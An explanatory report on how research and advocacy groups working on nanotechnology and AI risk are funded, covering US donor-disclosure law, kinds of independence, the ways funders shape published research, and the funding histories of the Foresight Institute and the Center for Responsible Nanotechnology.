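# Who funds research and advocacy on nanotechnology and AI risk, and how independent the groups are

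## The organisations, the two debates and what independence means

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that ordinarily requires human thought. Much of the public argument about the dangers of both has come from think tanks, campaign groups, university centres and non-profit testing organisations, which sell little or nothing. They depend on gifts, grants or company money, so people deciding how far to trust them often begin by asking who funds them. Some of these funding sources are public and others are hidden, and knowing them settles less than the groups' critics or defenders tend to assume.

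### The two debates

The nanotechnology debate had two separate subjects. Some groups, including the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 1986, concentrated on molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of nanoscale machines to build products atom by atom. Nobody has built such a system, but the worry was that one could lead to dangers such as large numbers of cheap weapons or sudden economic upheaval. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a smaller group with the same concern, warned in an early announcement carried by Nanotechnology Now that practical molecular nanotechnology "may not be far away".

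Other groups studied the toxicity of engineered nanomaterials, the particles, tubes and coatings that manufacturers already put into sunscreens, paints and sports equipment. They asked, for instance, whether the particles harm the lungs of workers who breathe them or build up in water and soil. The best-known of these groups was the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American grant-making charity, launched it with the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a think tank in Washington (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2005).

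According to a post on Foresight's blog, signed Christine, Foresight and the Wilson Center's project were complementary, with the project looking at the nearer term and Foresight at the longer term. The post also said that Pew's support made the project's funding "more centralized", while Foresight drew on members and the general public. This is Foresight's own favourable description of itself.

Some groups stress catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Others stress harms already occurring, such as hiring software that marks down women's applications or face recognition that leads the police to the wrong person. Some groups work on both. Critics of the first camp say that talk of future disaster distracts from what companies are doing now. People in that camp reply that harm on such a scale needs work before it happens, and that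 outside testing and legal liability would help with both kinds of harm.

The nanotechnology groups could largely ignore each other, because a carbon nanotube in a tennis racket has little to do with a hypothetical factory of molecular machines. The AI groups, by contrast, often write about the same companies and compete for the attention of the same legislators. Some critics also say that donors' preferences explain the emphasis on catastrophic risk, but that claim needs evidence about funding.

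### The kinds of organisation

A think tank produces policy research and tries to get governments and the public to use it. An advocacy organisation mainly aims to win a particular policy or change opinion. Many groups do some of both, and a group's name is a poor guide to how much of each it does.

University centres are research units whose staff hold academic posts but whose budgets often depend on outside grants. One nanotechnology example is the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which a National Academies report cites. Its main funder was the National Science Foundation, a government agency. Public money can also come with conditions and expectations, so it deserves the same scrutiny as company funding.

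Non-profit evaluators, a newer type of group in the AI debate, test companies' AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator that takes no company money can still depend on the companies, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

A trade association represents the firms in an industry and is funded by their dues, so it is at least clear whose interests are behind its work. Grantmakers are foundations or funds that give money to other organisations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker in the AI field. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. One grantmaker can fund several bodies that appear unconnected. When Pew launched the nanotechnology project, it was already supporting a genetics policy centre at Johns Hopkins University and an initiative on food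 and biotechnology at the University of Richmond.

### American legal forms and what the public can learn about donors

Most of the organisations in both debates are American, and most fall into a few categories under section 501(c) of the federal tax code. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for the research service of the US Congress, sets out the rules on political activity and on reporting to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

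| Legal form | Lobbying on legislation | Election campaigning | Donor names go to the IRS | The public can see donor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | Forbidden | Yes, for larger gifts | No |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Tightly restricted, with special taxes | Forbidden | Yes, for larger gifts | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if not the primary activity | No, only amounts | No |
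| 501(c)(6) trade association | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if not the primary activity | No, only amounts | No |

A public charity gets its money from a variety of sources, while a private foundation gets it from a few. Donors to either can generally deduct their gifts from taxable income, but donors to a 501(c)(4) group generally cannot. Chung observes that an organisation that could qualify as either a charity or a 501(c)(4) group tends to choose according to whether it values deductible gifts or political freedom more. Some organisations keep one of each.

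The limit on lobbying by charities still allows them to influence policy in several ways. The definition of lobbying may exclude non-partisan analysis and research. It also excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A think tank can therefore publish a study of how the government should regulate nanoparticles, and brief the regulators on it, without necessarily lobbying.

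Charities that want a firm limit on lobbying can elect an "expenditure test". It lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying tax-free, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million may spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one with $17 million reaches the cap. One law review article that Chung cites put the share of eligible charities making the election below 2%. The rest are subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do.

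Organisations report their donors to the IRS on Schedule B, an attachment to the annual tax return. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require an organisation to list everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. A charity with broad public support need list only those who also gave more than 2% of its total contributions, so one that raised $700,000 can leave out a donor of $11,000. Charities and political organisations under section 527 of the tax code must enter donors' names and addresses. Since the regulations changed in 2020, other groups have had to enter only the amounts, but they must keep the names and show them to the IRS on request.

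When the IRS (2020) announced that change, it said transparency would not be affected because the public part of the return stayed the same. That is correct for the public, which had never been able to see donors' names, but the tax agency itself stopped receiving them routinely. The literature on this subject usually calls spending by groups that need not name their donors publicly "dark money"; this report calls it undisclosed donor money. People often forget that it covers public charities as well as 501(c)(4) groups.

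Private foundations are an exception. The public can see who contributes to them, and their tax returns list the grants they pay, so a reader can often learn from a foundation's return what the recipient's return leaves out. This does not work when the donor is an individual, or when the money passes through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the charity makes grants on the donor's advice.

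A new group may also have no tax return of its own because it has a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes in tax-deductible gifts for a project without charitable status. *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), an explainer by the law firm Adler & Colvin, notes that the term has no single legal definition and describes several models. Under "Model A", the project becomes part of the sponsor, and its staff become the sponsor's staff. Under "Model C", the project stays separate and the sponsor passes money on to it as grants. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives typical fees of 10 to 15% for Model A and 4 to 9% for Model C.

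In both models the sponsor keeps legal control of the money, and Northeastern University School of Law lists "loss of independence" among the risks to the project. A sponsored institute therefore has to consider its sponsor as well as its donors. Under Model A, its gifts also appear in the sponsor's accounts with those of the sponsor's other projects. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called itself an "affiliate" of World Care, a 501(c)(3) charity, but affiliates are not always sponsored projects, and the term alone doesn't show what the legal arrangement was.

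California tried to go further by requiring charities that raised money there to give its attorney general the full Schedule B, including donors' names, in confidence. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) notes that two other states had such a rule, and that the California attorney general's office had mistakenly posted thousands of charities' donor lists. Two charities that had long filed redacted copies sued after the state threatened them with fines and suspension.

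In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down California's disclosure rule by six votes to three, for all charities and not only the two that sued. Justia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) summarises the reasoning. Forced disclosure of ties to an advocacy group can deter people from joining or giving, a principle from a 1958 case in which Alabama had sought the membership lists of the civil rights organisation NAACP. The government must therefore fit a disclosure rule narrowly to an important interest, though it need not choose the least restrictive means. California's interest in catching fraud was important, but the state did not use the forms to start investigations and had not shown that subpoenas or audit letters would work less well. The majority held that it made no difference that California promised confidentiality or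 that the IRS already had the names. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, and according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) she suggested that the ruling could reach beyond charities, for example to campaign contributions.

The Court went further in the same direction in April 2026, in a case about a New Jersey subpoena for the donor records of First Choice, a religious pregnancy centre. It held unanimously that the threat of the subpoena had already injured First Choice, which could therefore challenge the subpoena in federal court before it was enforced. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision — Right to Associate — Donor Privacy* (2026) explains that a request to keep the names confidential did not remove the harm. The ruling was about access to the courts, and Justice Neil Gorsuch called the question "narrow"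 (Deseret News, 2026).

Neither case concerned a law requiring think tanks to publish their main funders so that readers could judge them. Such a law would probably have to pass the same test of narrow fit, and its defenders would need a better reason than administrative convenience. For now, American public charities do not have to name their donors publicly.

British and European law leaves similar gaps. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a change in the law where that serves its charitable purpose, but a body with a political purpose cannot be a charity. Larger charities file public accounts, but these need not name ordinary donors. A think tank that is an ordinary company has no general duty to name its funders either, but groups that spend above set amounts on campaigning before a vote must register with the Electoral Commission and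 report larger donations. EU member states set their own charity law, but the EU institutions keep a joint Transparency Register of those who seek to influence them. Non-commercial bodies on the register, including think tanks, must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. This reveals funding concentration, the share of income that comes from one source, which no general American rule does for public charities.

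### Four senses of independence

"Independent" can mean several different things, and an institute can be independent in one sense but not in others. The Larkfield Institute, an invented think tank, studies the safety of nanoparticle coatings. A single private foundation provides $3.2 million of its $4 million annual budget.

*Financial* independence is the ability to survive the loss of any one funder, which Larkfield plainly lacks. American tax law applies a crude version of this test. A charity normally shows that it is publicly supported by getting at least a third of its support from the public, and one donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Larkfield would reach 22% at best and would have to qualify under a lower 10% threshold, based on other facts about itself. If its patron were a publicly supported charity instead of a private foundation,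 the whole $3.2 million would generally count as public support. The label "public charity" is therefore no evidence that an institute has many funders.

*Editorial* independence means that the authors, not the funder, decide what the institute publishes and concludes. Larkfield does well here. Under its grant agreement, the foundation does not see drafts, and the institute has twice published reports that the foundation disliked.

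*Personal* independence concerns staff, family and career ties. Larkfield's director used to work for the foundation, and her brother sits on its board. These ties are a conflict of interest because they could bias her judgment, whether or not they ever have. They would remain even if Larkfield replaced the foundation's money with other funding.

*Intellectual* independence, the absence of a shared outlook with the funder, is the hardest kind to observe. Suppose Larkfield's researchers and the foundation's officers trained in the same departments and agreed, long before any grant, that regulators worry too little about inhaled particles. Nobody would have to tell the researchers what to write. Such agreement is not misconduct, and sometimes people agree because the evidence is good. But it matters if the foundation chose Larkfield for its views, because the foundation then exerts influence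 by choosing whom to fund rather than by pressuring a group it already funds.

If the foundation left and forty coatings manufacturers replaced it with $100,000 each, no payer would hold more than 2.5% of the budget, so Larkfield could survive the loss of any one of them. But suppose the manufacturers all wanted the same answer about coatings and, in return for their money, required a committee of members to approve each report. Larkfield would then have gained financial independence, on the usual measure, but lost editorial independence, which the largest donor's share would not show.

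### Funding and the truth of a finding

If Larkfield reports that a coating is safe, the source of its budget cannot make the report false, and a critic who wants to refute it has to find a fault in the measurements or the reasoning. Funding should affect only how much weight readers give to a verdict they cannot check.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader thinks a coating has a 50% chance of being safe. An independent tester reports "safe" for 90% of safe coatings and, through error, for 20% of unsafe ones, so its favourable verdict should raise that chance to about 82%. A tester that depends on the manufacturers reports "safe" for 98% of safe coatings and 60% of unsafe ones, so its favourable verdict should raise the chance only to about 62%. An unfavourable verdict is stronger evidence when it comes from the dependent tester. It raises the chance that the coating is unsafe to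 about 95%, compared with about 89% for the independent tester. A finding that goes against the funder's interest therefore deserves extra weight.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real institute, and critics and defenders choose their own figures. A critic who treats industry money as proof of error in effect assumes that the dependent tester's verdict carries no information. That would be true only if the tester reported "safe" equally often for safe and unsafe coatings.

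An accurate report doesn't show that its publisher is independent, either. Larkfield's report on a coating may be accurate, and other laboratories may confirm it, even if the members' committee would have suppressed any other result. The funders may have been right about that coating. They may also have paid only for studies of the coatings they had least reason to worry about, in which case every published finding could be true and the collection as a whole would still mislead. Larkfield's independence depends on what it would have published if the coating had been harmful, and an accurate report on a harmless coating doesn't show that.

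## How funding can shape what an institute publishes

A funder has five main ways to affect what an institute publishes. It can choose whom to pay, steer the questions they study, control data or access they need, pressure them once they depend on the money, and promote the results it likes. Critics of a think tank usually have pressure in mind, and its staff usually answer, often truthfully, that no funder has ever told them what to write, but a funder can use the other four methods without doing so.

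### Selection of grantees

In selection, the funder pays people who already hold views it likes and then leaves them alone. Suppose 100 research groups study a disputed question and each publishes one report a year. Thirty groups hold view A and 70 hold other views, so 30% of the reports support A. A funder that favours A then gives 20 of the 30 groups enough money to publish five reports a year each. Those 20 groups now produce 100 reports, the other ten A groups produce 10, and the remaining 70 groups produce 70. View A's share rises to 110 of 180 reports, or 61%, without anyone changing their mind.

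A legislator's aide who counted reports would conclude that most experts hold A. Excluding the funded reports would overcorrect, leaving A with 10 of 80 reports, or 12.5%, and ignoring twenty groups that believe what they write. Counting each group once gives the right answer of 30%, but that method fails if the funder starts new groups instead of enlarging old ones. If it started 40 groups staffed by believers in A, half of all groups (70 of 140) would hold A.

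Pressure could produce the same total. If the funder got 31 of the other 70 groups to switch sides, and every group still published one report, then 61 of 100 reports would support A. Nobody could tell from a single year's reports which of the two had happened. That would require following particular groups over time to see whether their conclusions changed after the money arrived.

The effect of selection can also grow, because funded researchers publish more, win better posts and go on to review other people's papers and grant applications. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and the funding helped many of them become prominent, which could happen without any dishonesty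 on their part.

All grantmakers, including government agencies, choose whom to fund, and their choices can improve a literature. If a funder supports thirty groups that hold a correct view and were short of money, it has helped readers. But readers cannot tell from the number of reports whether the view is correct or the groups needed the money. A funder's list of grants shows whom it chose, but the best evidence of selection would be a list of the applicants it turned down, which funders rarely publish.

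### Choice of questions

A funder can also choose the research topics and let the researchers reach their own conclusions. If the foundation behind the Larkfield Institute, the invented think tank on nanoparticle coatings, pays for studies of inhaled particles but never of particles in rivers, Larkfield's reports may all be accurate, but the public will learn nothing from them about particles in rivers.

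Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of this effect in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. Nineteen compared the topics of company-funded and other research, and found that companies favoured questions about things that could be sold. This is to be expected and is not necessarily harmful. Seven used internal company documents, which showed that firms built up whole areas of research that supported their legal and policy positions. These documents are better evidence of intent, but firms whose private papers have become public may not be typical. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, most of whom were aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

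Companies sometimes fund or promote research to draw attention to other causes of a harm linked to their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Coca-Cola funded research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, and that the tobacco industry promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are real dangers, so a critic might find nothing wrong with the individual studies.

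They see the same pattern in research on social media. Facebook's researchers argued in a published study that users contributed more to political polarisation than the site's algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such work puts the responsibility on users, and much less research examines how the companies design their products.

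A reader who has a funder's full list of grants can look for a slant in the topics. It is harder to identify the questions nobody studied, because there are no publications on them.

### Control of data and access

A company that holds the only data on its product can shape research on that product without paying anyone. Social media companies gave academics extensive access to data in the mid-2010s, and most now give little or none. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete data they had already collected or pay $42,000 a month.

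When a company opens its records to researchers, it can choose who sees them and on what terms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a large study of the 2020 American election. The two academic leads already had ties to Meta, they could recruit only researchers who had taken part in an earlier Meta data programme, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The outside observer the project appointed called this "independence by permission".

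The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which is a standard protection against hiding unwelcome results, but this did not cover Meta's changes to the platform. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. The journal's reviewers and editors did not know this when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to a factory fitting filters on its chimneys only while somebody measures the pollution.

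They also object to the statistical tests. In an earlier study of the benefits of using Facebook, Meta's researchers accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. The election study used a stricter test that adjusted for the number of comparisons, and under it a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform no longer counted as significant. Stricter tests are good practice when researchers make many comparisons, so any fault was in the earlier, more lenient test.

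Some failures of access are probably accidents. Academics in the earlier data programme waited almost two years for Meta's data, and several papers had appeared before anyone noticed that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing from it. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check it against.

Access terms at least leave a written agreement, but a company's unpublished internal research leaves no public trace unless somebody leaks it. In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on children's safety. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

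### Pressure on a group already funded

Pressure changes what a group's staff write once the group has funding. The funder may give instructions or threaten to withdraw. Even if it does nothing, staff may soften a sentence or drop a topic because they are afraid of losing the grant.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, a study of corporate giving, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which funding may have influenced a group's public position. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly with no strings attached, to an American association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". The timing is suspicious, but the dentists could have had other reasons for the change, and the study reports no instruction from the company.

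Electricity companies were more direct with local chapters of the NAACP, giving them money and then asking them to help push for regulations friendly to fossil fuels. The practice was common enough that the NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing it.

A funder's instructions or threats can leave evidence, such as emails, contract clauses or accounts from staff who resigned. Self-censorship leaves almost no evidence, because cautious authors never write down what they fear would upset a funder. An institute's honest statement that no funder has interfered is therefore good evidence that it received no instructions, but only weak evidence that its staff don't censor themselves.

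### Amplification of agreeable results

Here the funder finds work it likes and pays to spread it through conferences, press officers, advertisements or briefings for officials. The research stays the same, but more people see it. If the funder of the hundred groups had left their output alone and paid only to put the thirty A reports on legislators' desks, the legislators might have read only those.

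A company can also shape what is known about its products by selectively publishing its favorable findings. Meta's researchers have published work suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, lengthens their lives and increases voter turnout. They have also published a study in which a measure against hate speech seemed to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study published by Facebook about a measure that failed, although some of the company's measures presumably have.

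The payment behind public promotion may be hidden. Leaked documents described Monsanto's funding of outside groups to argue against a ban on its weedkiller Roundup. In a 2010 email, a Monsanto executive stressed that the company should keep its role hidden, because people would find the information less credible if they knew Monsanto was involved.

### Measurements from medicine

Researchers have measured how funding affects results most extensively in medicine, where they have published hundreds of comparisons between company-funded and other trials since the mid-1990s. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, this is partly because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and because trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to combine.

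In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Studies funded by a product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harmful side effects, too few to show whether there was a difference.

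The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap. The company-funded studies randomised and tracked patients as well as the others did, and were better at "blinding", which means concealing from those involved who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The Cochrane reviewers write that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, which goes a little beyond what such a comparison can show, because companies may run trials mainly of products they already expect to work. They may also compare a product with a weak rival, which would bias the finding without breaking any rule of method.

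A newer paper, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 trials with at least some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded jointly with others. Highly cited trials are probably unusually successful, so these percentages would not hold for all trials. The gap could come from the funding itself or from differences in the kinds of trial that attract a second funder.

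Think tanks seldom run trials. Their staff more often assess other people's evidence, so their reports are more like review articles. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. The study also accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and the tobacco tie was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

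That gap is far larger than the one in the drug trials, perhaps because a reviewer has more freedom than a trial statistician. Its cause is still unclear. The industry may have changed its reviewers' minds, or it may have sought out the few scientists who already doubted the danger.

### Company gifts and comments on American rules

*Hall of Mirrors*, a study of non-profits that try to influence policy, comes closer to separating these explanations. American federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations and consider public comments on them before issuing a final rule. Bertrand and colleagues collected the comments posted between 2003 and 2016 by 892 large companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had received money from company foundations. They matched the comments with the gifts listed on the foundations' tax returns.

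They first asked whether a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company after a gift from that company's foundation. In any one year, only 0.175% of all possible company and non-profit pairs commented on the same rule. When they compared each pair with itself over time, a gift in the same year or the year before was associated with a 76% increase in that chance, to about 0.31%. The increase was 46% in their strictest model, which also accounted for yearly changes in how active each company and non-profit was. In that model, gifts made the year after a comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding past comments.

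They then used software that compares the words in two documents to measure how similar the comments were. After a gift, the non-profit's comment was closer to the company's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small shift. This result passes only a lenient statistical test, so it is much less secure than the first. Agencies' explanations of their final rules also resembled a company's comments more closely when a recent recipient of its money had commented too.

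Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the harsher one, "comments-for-sale", non-profits change what they say in return for money. In the milder one, "comments facilitation", a company finds a non-profit that already agrees with it on a coming rule and gives it the money to comment. The first corresponds roughly to pressure and the second to selection. They point out that the same company and non-profit agreed more closely after a gift than at other times, so the milder explanation would require companies to time their gifts very precisely, which they accept is possible.

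One of their examples could fit either reading. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. In 2011 the bank and the institute both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on mortgages unless the loans met a strict definition of safety. Both objected that large down payments would shut people out of buying homes. The bank had an obvious interest in a looser rule, but an institute that wants poorer families to own homes might also favor one. Bertrand and colleagues say they do not allege deception.

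Even if the milder reading is right, officials who don't know about the gift may mistake the non-profit's comment for independent support. Disclosure would reduce that problem without stopping anyone from giving or commenting.

The companies' foundations gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as their donors. That is nearly half as much as the estimated $538 million a year that the companies spent lobbying the same agencies. Most of the $251 million was presumably ordinary charity rather than payment for comments. But the study had no data on gifts that companies or their executives made directly, and a company with something to hide would probably give that way.

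### Research on AI and social media

Studies of technology research are newer, and they mostly measure industry ties and the attention papers receive rather than what the papers conclude. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It identified funders from the acknowledgements, so it missed any funder not listed there. About 10% of the papers named a company as a funder, and 51% named only public or non-profit funders. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

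Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. They appear to have calculated these shares by dividing each group's h5-index (the largest number n for which n of its papers have at least n citations each) by its number of papers. That ratio tends to fall as a group grows, whatever the quality of its papers, so the medians are a safer comparison. Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded work insular, but by their own measure the other two groups favoured papers of their own kind even more strongly.

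Company-funded papers may get more citations because the money amplifies them, or because companies hire strong researchers and produce widely used tools that other researchers cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Citation counts also do not measure whether funded papers reach conclusions that suit the funder.

Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial links to a large technology company. This figure measures conflicts of interest, not bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tried to estimate how often researchers disclose such links. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. This is only a rough sign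 of missing disclosure, because it compares people with papers and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of the researchers simply regard old funding as irrelevant. Their article makes its argument through selected examples, and it was supported by two philanthropic funders, Templeton World Charities and the Knight Foundation.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes missing disclosures in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers. The article argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt far-reaching rules. Five of the seventeen had company ties that it did not list. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI and data companies. The article later carried a note that several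 authors had unlisted affiliations and that it reflected only their personal views, but the note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's policy, so they also have a side in the dispute. Readers needed to know about the ties, though the omission does not show that the ties changed the argument.

### Applying these results to think tanks

These studies were not designed to measure the groups that write about the dangers of nanotechnology and AI, and the drug figures in particular do not transfer to them. A drug company gains directly when a trial favours its product, whereas many donors to think tanks have no product at stake and give because of beliefs they already hold. Those beliefs might bias a grantee as much as commercial interest does, or less, and the bias might run in the opposite direction, since a donor who fears a technology may prefer alarming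 reports to reassuring ones. The medical evidence is more relevant to institutes that depend on company money, but even there it can't be used to calculate how much to discount their findings.

The effect of funding is also harder to measure in think tanks than in drug trials. Trials of the same drug answer nearly the same question, while reports on AI regulation may differ in question, method and audience. Drug trials' funders are usually on record, but American public charities need not name their donors publicly.

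Most of the studies cannot tell whether funders pressured researchers or selected ones who already agreed with them. A contract that bars the funder from seeing drafts protects against pressure but not against selection, because the funder chose people who would write what it wanted anyway. The remedy for selection is more funders with different views.

A grantmaker with good records could help to settle whether funding changes what groups conclude or funders choose groups that already agree with them. It could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one, and track what both published over the next few years. If only the winners' conclusions moved towards the funder's view, selection would be a poor explanation, because the funder had judged the two sets of groups to be almost alike.

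## The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

The groups concerned with molecular manufacturing never had much money, and most of their known donors already expected the technology to work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 with Christine Peterson, his wife at the time, and James Bennett, who had co-founded a rocket company. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about "assemblers", microscopic machines that could build almost any product from atoms and copy themselves. He predicted cures for most diseases and very cheap goods, but warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control, a danger known as "grey goo", and that hostile governments could use the technology for war and oppression.

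### Who paid Foresight

Foresight's regular funding came from its members. The most committed, called Senior Associates, pledged five years of support. According to Foresight's own history, their annual gatherings gave them information and contacts for their "technical, academic, personal, and business goals", so some members may have hoped to profit from the technology as well as make it safe.

From the late 1990s Foresight also ran matching-gift drives most winters. A donor promised a sum, usually between $35,000 and $50,000, if other supporters gave enough by a deadline. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004* lists these drives. One met its $50,000 target and raised $100,000 including the match. In 1998 one Senior Associate offered the match, having made a similar offer before. The blog post signed Christine is broadly right that members and the public paid for Foresight,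 but a few larger donors clearly mattered too.

The biggest known gifts came from technology entrepreneurs. In 1991 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, helped fund two sister organizations: the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which does and funds research, and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology, which Bennett ran.

In 1993 two members, Marc Arnold and Ted Kaehler, funded the first Feynman Prize, $5,000 for research towards molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute (1993) gave special consideration to entries that clearly led towards a general-purpose assembler, and Drexler was one of the judges. In 1996 Arnold, who ran a wireless company, and James Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur, put up $250,000 for a Grand Prize for the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had claimed it by 2017.

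Von Ehr had a direct stake in the subject. He founded Zyvex, a startup that intended to build Drexler's assembler, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). Ralph Merkle, a Foresight director who defended the assembler idea to the magazine, joined Zyvex later that year.

Zyvex Labs also supported *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap*, a document on how to develop molecular manufacturing that Foresight produced with the research organisation Battelle between 2005 and 2007. The founding sponsor was the Waitt Family Foundation, a computer entrepreneur's charity. Sun Microsystems gave a grant, and Nanorex, which made software for designing molecular machines, gave direct support. Three American national laboratories hosted the working groups.

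Zyvex and Nanorex had a conflict of interest as sponsors of the 198-page plan, because a plan for developing a technology is useful to companies that hope to sell it. There is no sign that Von Ehr told Foresight what to write. He had little need to, because Foresight had been arguing for assemblers for ten years before he gave the prize money. He seems to have chosen a group that already shared his views rather than pressured it to adopt them.

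ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* gives figures from the institute's tax returns, starting in 2010.

| Year | Income | Gifts and grants received | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $136,880 | $110,761 | $131,233 |
| 2012 | $182,511 | $175,803 | $150,780 |
| 2013 | $814,135 | $761,037 | $209,328 |
| 2014 | $223,038 | $188,112 | $308,229 |
| 2016 | $278,578 | $261,643 | $403,089 |
| 2020 | $501,957 | $476,080 | $402,505 |
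| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $2,382,693 | $1,966,829 |
| 2024 | $9,356,634 | $8,006,985 | $3,749,519 |

At the start of the 2010s, Foresight's income was about enough to employ one or two professionals. Gifts more than quadrupled in 2013 and fell back the next year. One or a few large gifts would explain the jump, but the public part of the tax return names no donors. Foresight saved most of the money and ran deficits in each of the next three years, about $292,000 in all, so it did not have to please any particular donor to stay open during that time.

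### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix, an inventor and writer on nanomedicine, and Mike Treder, a business manager, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in New York in December 2002. In its announcement, CRN called its role "primarily educational". Treder said that the dream of cheap, clean manufacturing was in sight, "but so is the nightmare of accidental or deliberate misuse".

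CRN said it relied on small grants and gifts from individuals. None of its known supporters is a company with a stake in molecular manufacturing, but small gifts from individuals rarely leave a public record. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists CRN's 2013 income and assets as "not available".

There are two likely reasons why CRN has no public accounts. Its income may have been below $50,000, and American charities of that size file only a short electronic notice, without accounts. Its gifts may also have passed through the books of its affiliate, World Care. In either case, a reader cannot check CRN's description of its funding.

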